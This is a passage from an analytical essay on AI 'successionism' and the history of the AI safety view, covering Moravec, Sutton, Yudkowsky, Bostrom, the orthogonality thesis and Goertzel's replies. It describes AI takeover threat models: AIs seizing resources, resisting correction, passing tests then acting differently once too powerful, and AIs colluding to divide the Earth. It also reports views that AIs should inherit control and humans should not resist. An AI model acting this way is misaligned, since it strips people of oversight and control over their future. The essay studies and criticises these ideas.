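Other writers have tried to say which successors would be good enough. Daniel Faggella runs a series of interviews about a "worthy successor", and his *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures* describes the subject of the series as the kinds of posthuman intelligence that "deserve to steer the future". This makes the missing premise explicit, because it implies that some machines don't deserve to take over.

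In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued that humans should give AIs most high-stakes decisions, but only after strong evidence that the AIs were not secretly scheming. The AIs would also need to be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, stable in their preferences, and far more intelligent than people. They would need to have shown good judgement in lower-stakes work, such as running a company.

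The author guessed that a future following a fair compromise among moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that a future with no moral direction would have less than a tenth of the compromise's value. If those guesses are right, leaving humans in charge could lose over 99% of the possible value. But the figures depend on a view of ethics in which filling space with happy minds matters enormously, and many people who want humanity to continue don't hold that view.

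It is hard to tell how common the successor view is among people who build AI. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reported on a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price about "cheerful apocalyptics" in the industry. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) called for a new humanism to stop "AI successionists" from winning.

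Three days after the Vox article, The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) described a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests they were the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. He expected them to upload instead. This is a hope for personal survival, and someone could hold it and still be appalled by the idea of machines replacing everyone.

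Critics sometimes blur the same distinction. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* called Moravec and Kurzweil "extinctionists", although Kurzweil meant his pattern view to explain how people could survive.

### Has anyone agreed to this?

In a 1995 *Wired* interview excerpted by Elon University, Moravec said robots would no more make humanity extinct than a new generation of children makes the previous generation of adults extinct. But adults grow old and die whether or not they have children, and children don't usually displace them. Robots, by contrast, could cause human extinction by taking over the world's resources. Very few people have consented to humanity's replacement, and most of those affected would have had no part in building the robots.

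Sutton told Patel that most people already have little influence over nuclear weapons or national governments. This is true, but people with little say in their future have not agreed to have none. He also thought that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. Voluntary change has to include the freedom to refuse, which is hard to reconcile with his remarks, quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, that AIs might "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist" succession.

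Bentham's Bulldog compared giving power to AIs with electing representatives. The comparison's main weakness is that voters can remove a representative at the next election but probably couldn't remove a superintelligence. The blogger also suggested giving AIs political rights, which would eventually let them make nearly all decisions because there would be so many of them. But software is easy to copy, so if every copy had a vote, whoever owned the most computers could create a majority.

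The more attractive suggestion is that humans could keep the resources near them while AIs used the rest of space. By Moravec's figures, the AIs would give up almost nothing by guaranteeing this, but humans would have difficulty enforcing the guarantee once they were much weaker than the AIs.

Bentham's Bulldog also argued that keeping humans in control might deny rights to far more digital minds than there are people. That would be a grave wrong if those minds existed and could suffer. It is less clear that people owe power to minds they could still decide not to create.

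### Would the successors be conscious?

If machines had no experiences, a universe full of them might contain great works of engineering but nobody to enjoy them. Even people who don't mind being replaced by happier or wiser beings could object to being replaced by such machines.

Jezos and bayeslord answered that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. They supposed that consciousness appears when intelligence becomes complex enough. If so, the objection fails, but they gave no evidence for this in their notes, and it is the point in dispute. Brains might instead use consciousness to do something that a machine can do without it, and competition would then favour whichever method used fewer resources.

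Moravec used the word "consciousness" broadly. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* he wrote that a chess program's consciousness was "pure chess". If he meant only that the program processes information about chess, the description doesn't show that it feels anything.

Chalmers's argument about gradual replacement could support the claim that an upload would be conscious. But a successor designed for some other purpose might not share the organisation of a human brain, in which case the argument wouldn't apply.

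Kurzweil predicted that people will come to treat AI as conscious whether or not science proves it, and the writer Giulio Prisco found this encouraging. The prediction may well come true, but people could be wrong that AI is conscious, and the more readily they believe it, the less likely they are to notice a mistake before they hand over the future to it.

### What the word "children" assumes

In Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), Prisco reviewed a debate among four former members of the extropians' list. He was convinced that the future belonged to superintelligent AI, and he urged people to think of AIs as conscious persons and "our mind children". He thought that AIs treated as slaves would find ways to free themselves, and he hoped instead for coexistence based on trade and concessions from both sides.

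Hanson also described AIs as humanity's children in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He complained that fear had held back nuclear energy, genetic engineering and other promising technologies, and he wanted people to free their artificial descendants to choose what they become.

Parents can accept a great deal of change in their children partly because they know roughly what their children will be like. A child has a human brain and is very likely to feel pain, form attachments and care what others think. Nobody has to design these traits. The missing premise was supposed to establish whether machines will have anything similar, and calling machines children makes the answer sound obvious.

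Sutton thought that people could choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring. This is right in one sense, since parents who adopt a child do become its family. But adopting a child doesn't determine its character, and regarding AIs as family wouldn't determine their character either. Patel pointed out that even shared humanity isn't enough to make successors acceptable, since anyone who learned that the next generation of humans would be Nazis would be alarmed about giving it power.

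Part of the case for mind children survives this objection. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton has argued that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, and that in some contexts people might treat them more like citizens than tools. If AIs can suffer, people have a duty to treat them decently, even if humans and AIs have nothing else in common. But that duty doesn't require people to give AIs control of the future.

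Patel took the comparison with children more literally. Good parents don't plan their children's whole lives, but they try to make them honest and unwilling to cause harm, and he thought developers should do the same for AI. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but he thought parents could still give their children a good education.

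## How the safety view grew out of the same circle

Before Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the safety view, his views were closer to Hans Moravec's than to Max More's. As a teenager he wanted someone to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, and he trusted it to decide what should happen to people. About six years later he concluded that his plan would have killed everyone.

### In a hurry

In November 1996 Tim Freeman, a reader of Yudkowsky's web pages, wrote to him to question this goal. Yudkowsky (1996) copied their exchange to the extropians' list in *Interim purpose*. Freeman thought people should try to make a good singularity as likely as possible, even if that meant waiting. Nobody knew how to build a stable society of enhanced people, or even one stable enhanced person, and he saw a good chance that the singularity would not happen by 2035.

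Yudkowsky, who was 17, replied that the fastest route was also the most likely to succeed, because civilisation might not last long enough for a slower one. He wrote that if the singularity didn't happen by 2035, it never would. He thought it might come 14 hours after he, or the right sort of enhanced person, walked into a nanotechnology laboratory.

Freeman also worried that people revived from cryonic storage would be little more than pets. Yudkowsky answered that they could upload and then upgrade. "The Powers will be ethical," he wrote of superintelligent beings, and he claimed to be more certain of this than of the next sunrise. He thought they would kill people for their spare atoms only if human survival threatened them and human life had no meaning. By 2008 he was using the same image to argue the opposite, that an AI could kill people without hating them because it could use their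 atoms for something else.

In August 1999 Yudkowsky gave a more careful argument for hurrying. He predicted that if he did nothing, there would be a war fought with nanotechnology, then AI, then uploading. He saw AI as the first desirable thing in that sequence, so he wanted to bring it forward. If uploading had come before AI, he said, he would have supported uploading instead.

Yudkowsky was replying to a discussion in which More had said he had no interest in being superseded by something better and wanted to become something better himself. Another member, den Otter, thought nobody should experiment with powerful AI until people had enhanced themselves enough to deal with it. Yudkowsky did not care whether AIs replaced people or uploaded them, since he thought the first superintelligences would know best. He said his own job was to "create an SI and protect it from interference". He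 would have opposed anyone who tried to program human extinction into the first AIs, but also anyone who insisted on human survival at all costs.

### How he explained the mistake

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of blog posts in September 2008. In one of them, *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he wrote that he grew up seeing history as a struggle between the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the people who tried to stop them. He therefore distrusted anyone who said technology had risks as well as benefits.

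His first doubts came in 1997 or 1998, when fellow enthusiasts claimed that it would be easy to defend against nanotechnology, perhaps with diamond walls. He pointed out that diamond would not withstand a nuclear weapon. He recalled noticing during that argument that a technology could wipe out intelligent life on Earth. But he changed very little as a result. He had already wanted to build AI quickly, and now he wanted to build it before anyone developed nanotechnology.

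His dates are less reliable than the rest of the story. He admitted he was unsure of the order of events, and his letter to Freeman shows that he already thought time was short in 1996. One of his readers remembered the later part of the change happening about a year earlier than he said.

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructed the argument he had relied on in 1997. Let *p* be the chance that life has some meaning, and let *D* be how much better things would be, in that case, if someone built a superintelligence. If life has no meaning, no outcome is better than any other, so building one makes no difference. Then

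expected gain from building = p × D + (1 − p) × 0 = p × D.

He concluded that he could ignore the possibility that life was meaningless. People had argued about the meaning of life for thousands of years without settling it, so he thought they needed a superintelligence to find it. In his view, anyone who objected that the machine would wipe out humanity was claiming either that this was the right thing to do or that nothing was right.

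The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that the decision depends on *D*, which could be negative. For *D* to be positive, the machine would have to find out what was right and then do it. The young Yudkowsky had assumed that any mind that worked out what it should do would inevitably do it. Nick Bostrom had doubted a similar assumption in a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted on the list, but Yudkowsky was not persuaded.

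### Friendly AI

In 2000 Yudkowsky started to study how to give an AI a morality, as a fallback in case life turned out to be meaningless. He later believed that having a fallback had let him gradually admit that the main plan might be wrong.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which is nearly book length, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that can make and carry out plans in the real world and that helps people rather than harming them. He argued that the design could not depend on the AI remaining less intelligent than people or believing something false, because neither would last. He also thought it safest to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force, so it would have to behave well because of its own goals.

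Yudkowsky discussed a story in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The AI turns the whole solar system into computers to work on it, and everyone dies. At the time, Yudkowsky was fairly hopeful about avoiding such disasters. Everyone who hears the story knows at once that the AI has done something terrible, so he thought an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement might need no special restrictions. Ideally, it would do the right thing even if all its programmers had been wrong about what that was.

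But an AI could understand the judgement perfectly and still not act on it. Yudkowsky wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he saw this clearly only when he grasped the general idea of an optimisation process, which he defined as one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". Natural selection does this without foresight when it produces an eye, and a human engineer does it by planning. The third example, from a science-fiction story he was writing, was a physical effect that produced a particular outcome without thought or evolution.

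Comparing the three helped him stop assuming that a sufficiently wise mind would reconsider its goal. An optimiser would steer the future towards its goal, and that goal could be anything. When he went back to the AI he had designed in 1997, he concluded that it would have killed everyone and filled the space it could reach with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

Two texts from 2004 confirm that the change was complete by then. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "Artificial Intelligence" for what he wanted to build. That December, he told another mailing list that he had once been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs".

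### Bostrom's path

Bostrom joined the extropians' list in the mid-1990s and never seems to have shared Yudkowsky's early confidence. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), he called for a "philosophy of superintelligence" and gave more than a 50% chance that someone would create a superintelligence within 40 years. He asked whether its makers could program it to be good, whether it could outwit them, and whether they could use one superintelligence to control another.

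As an example of the work philosophers could do, Bostrom considered a superintelligence that can rewrite itself. If its makers rewarded it with pleasure for solving a physics problem, it would soon realise that it could switch on the pleasure directly, and it would lose interest in physics. His solution was to give it an external goal. If it ultimately wanted to solve the problem, it would have no reason to trick itself into feeling that it had succeeded. He also warned readers not to assume that a superintelligence would share human psychology.

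Bostrom's solution also makes a badly chosen goal so dangerous. A machine designed only to seek pleasure might leave the world alone once it had secured its supply, but one with an external goal would keep changing the world. Bostrom did not draw this conclusion in the passage, and he wrote more in the paper about the dangers of nanotechnology. In a footnote, he allowed that the replacement of humanity by "something arguably superior" might not count as doomsday.

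His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* named the worry and defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or to reduce its potential permanently and drastically. His list of such risks included a badly programmed superintelligence, such as one that turns the solar system into a calculating machine to solve a mathematical problem.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) grew from a chapter of a planned book about catastrophic risks in general, according to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). *Superintelligence* includes a fable about sparrows who go looking for an owl's egg because they want a big, strong bird to help them build nests. One sparrow thinks they should learn how to tame an owl first, but the others don't listen. The book also carefully states two claims that the safety view depends on. One is the orthogonality thesis, that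 almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The other is that almost any final goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

### The argument and the paperclips

The argument that both men arrived at goes roughly as follows:

1. People value many particular things, including friendship, freedom, variety and knowing the truth. No short formula covers them all.
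2. An AI will not have these values just because it is intelligent, so its makers have to give them to it.
3. A powerful optimiser pursues the goal it actually has. It may know that its makers meant something else, but that gives it no reason to change.
4. More matter, more energy and less interference help with almost any goal, so the AI will try to take what people need and will resist correction.
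5. If its goal leaves out something people value, the future will probably leave it out too.

Yudkowsky called the problem behind the last step the fragility of value. In a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*, he imagined a mind with every human value except boredom. It might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. Most people would find such a future almost worthless, even though only one value was missing.

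How fragile value is depends on how the parts combine. Suppose that ten things make life good, each with a score between 0 and 1, and that an AI raises nine of them to 1 and reduces the other to 0. If the future is worth the average of the scores, it is worth 0.9, which is excellent. If it is worth the product, it is worth

1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

Yudkowsky claims that value often works more like the product. This is convincing for consciousness, since a world where nobody experiences anything would seem worthless to most people, however beautiful it was. It is less convincing for music. A future without music would be a real loss, but people could still live well in it. So the danger depends on which value is missing, and the makers of an AI might not know they had left one out.

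The paperclip example shows why a missing value might fall to zero. Somebody tells a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible. In Bostrom's version, which Ough quotes, it transforms "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities". An adult's body contains about four grams of iron, enough for a few paperclips. No human factory manager would kill someone for that, because managers care about other things. The AI's only goal is to make paperclips, so even that small gain is reason enough to kill.

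Bostrom usually gets the credit for this example, but Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg each think they may have thought of it first. The three belonged to the same circle, so it may be impossible to find out who did. The similar story about the Riemann hypothesis is older, and people usually attribute it to Marvin Minsky.

Yudkowsky has complained that the paperclip story misleads people into thinking it is about a careless order. He had in mind makers who wanted something sensible but ended up with an AI that cared about something worthless, like tiny objects shaped like paperclips. More careful instructions might prevent a disaster caused by a careless order, but not the kind he meant.

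### From building it safely to not building it

The second kind of disaster is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the institute Yudkowsky co-founded. They point out that nobody writes the goals of a modern AI. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and they can't read those numbers to learn what it will try to do when conditions change.

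The book compares this to evolution, which shaped people to enjoy energy-rich food. Once people were clever enough, they invented sweeteners with almost no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might come to want something that resembled helpfulness only during training. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die, and they call for an international ban.

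This was Yudkowsky's second major change of mind. In 2001 he still wanted to build a superintelligence, provided it was Friendly. The table of contents of *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation and giving up the technology with a minus sign, and "selective support" with a plus.

The comparison with evolution shows that training can produce goals that differ from the ones it rewarded, which is a weaker conclusion than the book's title. But people who drink diet cola mostly still want food, and many want children, so evolution's "training" partly succeeded. Developers can also test an AI and correct it far more often than evolution could correct people. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a system can pass every test and still act differently once it is too powerful to correct. Whether partial success would be enough depends, again, on how fragile value is.

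### What the safety view kept

Yudkowsky and Bostrom kept most of what the extropians believed about persons. In 2008 Yudkowsky added an argument from quantum mechanics to the case for the pattern view. Two electrons have no separate identities, so it makes no physical sense to ask whether a body still has the same electrons. This removes one reason for preferring the original brain to a copy, but it doesn't affect Olson's view that a person is a living organism, because an organism can replace its atoms and remain the same organism.

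In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. This is a weaker claim than patternism, because it doesn't imply that an upload would be the same person as the original.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also continued to support cryonics. At the end of their long 2008 debate about AI, Hanson published a post called "We Agree: Get Froze", and Yudkowsky published one called "You Only Live Twice".

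The hope of a posthuman future survived too. Under Bostrom's 2002 definition, which an extropian could have written, humanity could live on for millions of years and still suffer an existential disaster if something permanently prevented it from developing into anything greater. Many people who worry about AI today would be satisfied if humanity carried on as it is, and they may not realise that the founders of the safety view would have considered this a catastrophe.

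### What it dropped

The safety view departed from extropian thought mainly by giving up trust in trial and error. In More's open society, people try things, learn from the failures, and copy what works. Bostrom argued in 2002 that this could not work for existential risks, because nobody would be left to learn from the first failure.

Yudkowsky kept the extropian attitude to most other technologies. In *Raised in Technophilia* he cited estimates that slow drug approval in the United States prevented 5,000 casualties a year by keeping harmful drugs off the market, and caused between 20,000 and 120,000 by delaying good ones. One reader objected that the estimates left out the worthless or dangerous products that nobody submits because a regulator exists. Even if the figures are right, they don't apply to superintelligence, because doctors can stop prescribing a harmful drug but people might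 be unable to stop a harmful superintelligence.

He also stopped believing that doing one's best was good enough. In 1997 he had thought he should act on his best guess, because so many lives depended on speed. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he wrote that even a plan with a good argument proving it better than every alternative could still kill the person who followed it.

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom also rejected the extropian trust in spontaneous order. He wrote that humanity could lose its potential if competition gradually eroded the things people value, much as it did for the uploaded people in Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace*. This could happen without anyone making a programming error. Max More had treated a decentralised society as protection against one person's mistakes, but decentralisation does not protect against losses caused by competition itself.

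### One mind with one goal

The optimists' best reply is that the argument assumes a single mind with a fixed goal. Roko, commenting on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, made the point about goals. He denied that his own mind was an optimiser of the kind Yudkowsky described, and he knew of no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become one. The mathematics of such a mind is simple, but he didn't think this was a reason to build it.

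When another reader asked him for an example of a mind that didn't maximise anything, Roko described a world with only two states, A and B, and a program that switches between them forever. The program can't be maximising the value of the state it is in, because it always leaves. Someone suggested that the program might value switching. Roko replied that if a goal can be about the whole history of the world, every possible agent maximises something, because one can always give a score of 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else.

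He was right about this. If even a program that mindlessly flips a switch counts as an optimiser, calling an AI an optimiser does not show whether it is dangerous. The safety argument needs the stronger claim that future AIs will care about some state of the world and keep finding new ways to bring it about. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not perfect maximisers but didn't think this affected his main point.

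There are good reasons to take the stronger claim seriously. Companies want AIs that can finish long tasks despite obstacles, so they have an incentive to build systems that pursue goals persistently. An AI wouldn't need a single fixed goal to be dangerous. Humans have many changeable goals, yet they have driven other species to extinction, often without meaning to.

The assumption of a single mind is easier to challenge. In the 1999 discussion, More wrote that even very powerful and intelligent beings should benefit from cooperation and exchange, and that he would not want anyone, including himself, to have total control. If there were many AIs of similar power, one that wanted to turn the Earth into paperclips would have to overcome all the others, most of which would want to use it differently.

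Having many different AIs, as More hoped, would make it less likely that one badly chosen goal decided everything. But it would protect people only if some of the AIs cared about them, or if people still had something the AIs needed. Otherwise the AIs might cooperate with one another and divide up the Earth without consulting anyone else. The AIs might also vary less than More hoped, because companies run many copies of the same model, and a mistake in the model's goals would be in every copy.

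## Does greater intelligence bring better values?

The goals that developers give an AI would matter much less if every sufficiently intelligent mind came to have good goals. The young Yudkowsky believed something close to this would happen. Bostrom disagreed, and the two argued about it on the extropians' mailing list over the winter of 1998–99.

### The exchange of December 1998

Yudkowsky had argued that because nobody knows what the objective morality is, people should bring about a singularity and let better minds find out. On 4 December Bostrom objected that people already know some moral truths. Probably everyone on the list, he said, knew that it was wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. He argued that if it was also good for people now alive to survive the singularity, that should affect when people pushed for it and how hard.

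Yudkowsky replied the same day. He would not claim to know that such torture was wrong, only that it was "with at least 90% probability, not right", though he added that he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. As for survival, he thought people could leave the question to the superintelligences. He saw three possibilities:

1. Saving humanity really is the moral thing to do. Superintelligences will follow the same reasoning and do it.
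2. The reasoning is mistaken. They will see the mistake and ignore it.
3. Morality has no hold on superintelligences. Then "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out without building one.

Bostrom thought it quite possible that morality would have no influence on superintelligent minds. In a message that Yudkowsky quoted on 6 December, he pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he saw no reason why this should become impossible above some level of intelligence. He agreed that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad. But he thought it might not act on that knowledge, so he wanted its makers to build in strong moral drives.

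Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked Bostrom to define "human", and warned that a slightly too rigid definition might force people to live for billions of years without being allowed to upload or even relieve their boredom. He hoped that an AI that looked for correct answers would cancel out its programmers' early mistakes as it learned, but feared that the mistakes would grow if it served a particular set of values. He estimated a 1% chance that built-in values could lead to paradise when the alternative was extermination.

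The next day Bostrom (1998) set out his plan in more detail. The makers would define a moral system that placed great value on human survival, and give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. It could work out how they had meant the system to apply in particular cases. The makers could also add a clause that let humans and their descendants override the other rules by democratic vote. He admitted that the result might be disastrous if they got it wrong. He also thought people should favour human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, simply because they want to survive.

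John Clark, another member, doubted that anyone could control a vastly more intelligent mind. Bostrom answered that the trick was to choose its values so that it would not want to hurt people. He compared this to a society that needs no police because nobody wants to commit crimes.

Yudkowsky later judged that he had been wrong about the main point, but his complaint about rigid definitions was sound. It is an early form of his argument that value is fragile. Bostrom answered that the AI would interpret its values as people intended, but this works only if its makers can first give it the desire to do so.

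### Would a superintelligence have goals at all?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in February 1999, in a thread that came to be called "Posthuman mind control". Bostrom had written that a being with a fundamental value doesn't want to change it. Yudkowsky disagreed and gave himself as a counterexample. He was trying to abolish his own survival instinct, because evolution had produced it for reasons that had nothing to do with what was right.

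He also claimed that an AI could reason its way to goals without starting with any. Yudkowsky explained the argument on 24 February. An AI doesn't know whether anything has value. If nothing does, no action is better than any other, so that possibility can't affect which action it should choose. The AI should therefore act as if something had value, and try to discover what. He had used the same reasoning in 1997 to set aside the chance that life was meaningless.

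This does not settle which things have value. Yudkowsky thought joy was more likely to be good than pain. But an AI that had never felt either might assign a 1% chance to joy being good and a 1% chance to its being equally bad. The two would cancel, and the AI would have no reason to prefer joy. Yudkowsky was relying on a judgement he already had as a human being. He also assumed that the AI would care about whatever turned out to be valuable, an assumption Bostrom had questioned in December.

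Bostrom proposed a compromise in which makers could give superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value, and let them change it once they were intelligent enough not to make stupid mistakes. If there was an objective morality, the superintelligences would discover it and correct themselves. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with this as an outcome of the debate, though he would rather explain good goals to the AI than impose them. The two men could accept the same plan because they expected different results from it. On Bostrom's theory, an AI that respected human rights would not want to stop, so letting it change its values would pose little risk to people.

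The next day Yudkowsky went further and wrote that superintelligences probably would not have goal systems at all. He regarded goals as an accident of how human minds are built. Bostrom replied that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action, so anything that behaves intelligently has goals by definition. He imagined a military commander who feels no emotion but still has to know that he is trying to defeat the enemy.

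Bostrom was probably right about any system that acts in the world, but a definition can't show how long a system will keep the same goal. Yudkowsky had a better case on that point. He wrote that people change their fundamental values whenever they change religion, and that his own had gone from survival to serving humanity, then to bringing about a singularity, and finally to "do what is right". Bostrom answered that a value someone calls fundamental may not be, and that changes like those at puberty aren't rational choices. Yudkowsky asked whether fundamental values were then just the values that don't change. The question was fair, because if Bostrom reclassified every value that somebody gave up, no example could count against his view.

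The safety view does not depend on Bostrom's claim, because an AI whose values drift is no safer than one whose values are fixed unless something makes them drift in a good direction. Billy Brown, another participant, suggested that if posthumans adopted a morality people disliked, it would be because human values naturally led there, and asked whether people had a right to expect more. Bostrom said they did have that right if competition had produced selfish AIs that wiped out humanity to take its resources. Yudkowsky couldn't imagine anyone being foolish enough to build an AI that wanted to survive and reproduce, but Bostrom suspected that many people would build one.

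### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Thirteen years later, Bostrom set out the standard version of his side of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals, which are what an agent wants for their own sake, are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A highly intelligent agent could therefore have almost any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

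He allowed some exceptions. A very simple mind might have too little memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The philosopher David Hume held that a belief, even one about what is good, cannot make anyone act without some desire. Hume's view supports the thesis, but Bostrom did not rely on it. Even if some moral beliefs can motivate people on their own, an AI might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

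Bostrom borrowed an example from Parfit, who imagined a hedonist who cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would always choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom could accept that, because the man could still be brilliant at satisfying his preferences, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays. An AI whose preferences were irrational in the same way could be just as good at satisfying them.

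Much of the dispute comes from treating three different claims about a superintelligence as one. The first is that it could know what is good. The second is that this knowledge would motivate it to act well. The third is that the way people actually train AIs would give it good values, whatever is true of minds in general.

| Position | It could know what is good | The knowledge would make it act well | Training would in practice give it good values |
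|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in 1998 | Needs this | Needs this | Doesn't need this |
| Bostrom | Accepts this | Denies that it is guaranteed | Thinks its makers would have to bring this about deliberately |
| Goertzel | Doesn't need this | Would be helped by this | Needs this |
| Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025 | Can accept this | Have to deny this | Have to deny this for current methods |

Bostrom has long accepted that a superintelligence could surpass humans in moral thinking. He argued this in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but also argued that the superintelligence's designers would choose its original motivations.

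If the orthogonality thesis is true, it refutes the position Yudkowsky held in 1998, but it does much less to weaken optimism that relies on training. Bostrom noted that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal or one that respects humans. It also doesn't show which goals a particular system will have. To predict disaster from the thesis, safety advocates have to show that training is likely to go wrong.

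### Moral truth as a motive

Some philosophers believe that moral truths exist independently of what anyone wants, and that anyone who fully understands one has a motive to act on it. If they are right, a superintelligence would presumably discover moral truths, as it would mathematical ones, and would then have a motive to be good. On this view, an obsession with paperclips is a mistake, like indifference to pain on future Tuesdays, and a very intelligent mind should notice that nothing about paperclips justifies the obsession.

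This gives the AI a motive, though perhaps a weak one. Many people sincerely believe they should give more to charity but spend the money on a holiday instead. Bostrom's distinction also allows for an AI that plans superbly but lacks whatever faculty it needs to understand moral truths fully.

Even if the argument succeeds, people might not like the result. In December 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that it would be immoral to make sure that superintelligences were kind to humans and let them upload. He relied on moral truth to guide the machines, and he feared that the human desire to survive was wrong. Anyone who wants reassurance from moral realism therefore also has to assume that the true morality protects human beings, which seems likely to most people.

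### Cooperation and trade

A more modest argument is that intelligent beings behave well because it benefits them. Cheats lose partners, and most wars destroy more than the winner gains. In 1998 even Yudkowsky thought that any being short of superintelligence was subject to game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others do.

Whether cooperation is worthwhile depends on how strong the other party is. Suppose people control resources that an AI values at 100, and that it would gain 30 by trading with them. If it tried to take everything, it would have a 20% chance of success and would lose 40 in the fight. The attempt is worth 0.2 × 100 − 40 = −20, so trade is better. If the AI became strong enough to succeed 99% of the time and lose only 1, the attempt would be worth 0.99 × 100 − 1 = 98, even though the AI's values had not changed. A record of honest trading is therefore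 weak evidence of how an AI would behave once it became stronger.

Optimists can answer with a point from Bostrom's own paper. An agent that nobody trusts misses good deals, so it might choose to make keeping its promises a final goal and let its partners verify the change. An AI that did this while it still needed people would keep its promises after it stopped needing them. This is the best form of the argument, because the good behaviour no longer depends on the balance of power. But people would have to check the AI's goals, which they can't currently do reliably. AIs might be better at checking each other's goals, in which case they could make binding deals that left people out.

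### Goertzel's replies to Yudkowsky

Goertzel has known Yudkowsky since the late 1990s, and for a time he was director of research at the Singularity Institute, the organisation Yudkowsky co-founded. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, attacked the claim that anyone who built advanced artificial general intelligence (AGI) without something like a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. He complained that he couldn't find a clear argument for this, so he put one together himself:

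1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would soon lose respect for the real ones.
3. Once an AI reached a certain level it would probably improve itself very fast, and people couldn't stop it.
4. Unless its design was provably friendly, the result would probably have no respect for people's right to exist.

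Goertzel found the claim about random minds fairly plausible, but he saw no careful argument for the rest. He thought human value was robust, since it has changed greatly over history and already takes many forms. He also doubted that a proof of safety was possible, because any proof would depend on current physics and on a precise definition of "safety" that nobody has.

Goertzel proposed instead to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics by experiment. He wrote that humanity could then decide together whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. This plan is reasonable if the early systems are too weak to do harm and similar enough to later ones for the findings to apply.

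Goertzel (2025) gave a bolder answer to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He pointed out that people will build AIs that start with some version of human values and the job of serving at least some humans, rather than pick a mind at random. He granted that a brilliant mind could in theory have a stupid value system, but argued that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. Mammals, for example, are generally more intelligent than reptiles and also more compassionate, and humans can sympathise with a wider range of creatures than other mammals can.

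He is right that random minds are irrelevant, and safety advocates who argue from them should stop. But Yudkowsky and Soares based their book on a different worry, that training selects for good behaviour and may produce motives that resemble good values only while training lasts. An AI raised among people could still have that fault.

The comparison with mammals is weak evidence. Mammals feed and protect their young, and many live in groups, so natural selection favored caring for reasons that had little to do with intelligence. Octopuses are clever and mostly solitary, and people don't generally think of them as compassionate. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* uses examples of highly intelligent people to suggest that intelligence had little effect on their ethics.

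Goertzel also thought language models had shown that intelligence and values aren't orthogonal, since developers can influence the models' behaviour through training. This supports his hope that people can teach values to machines, but it isn't evidence against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If training can change a model's values in either direction while leaving its abilities much the same, intelligence and values are fairly independent. Goertzel doesn't expect language models to become AGI, so he needs a reason to think that what works on them will also work on the different kind of system he is building.

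### Values in current models

The largest study of language models' preferences supports parts of both cases. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these descriptions to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models and asked which outcome each model preferred. They presented each pair in both orders, because a model might favour whichever option came first, and repeated the questions.

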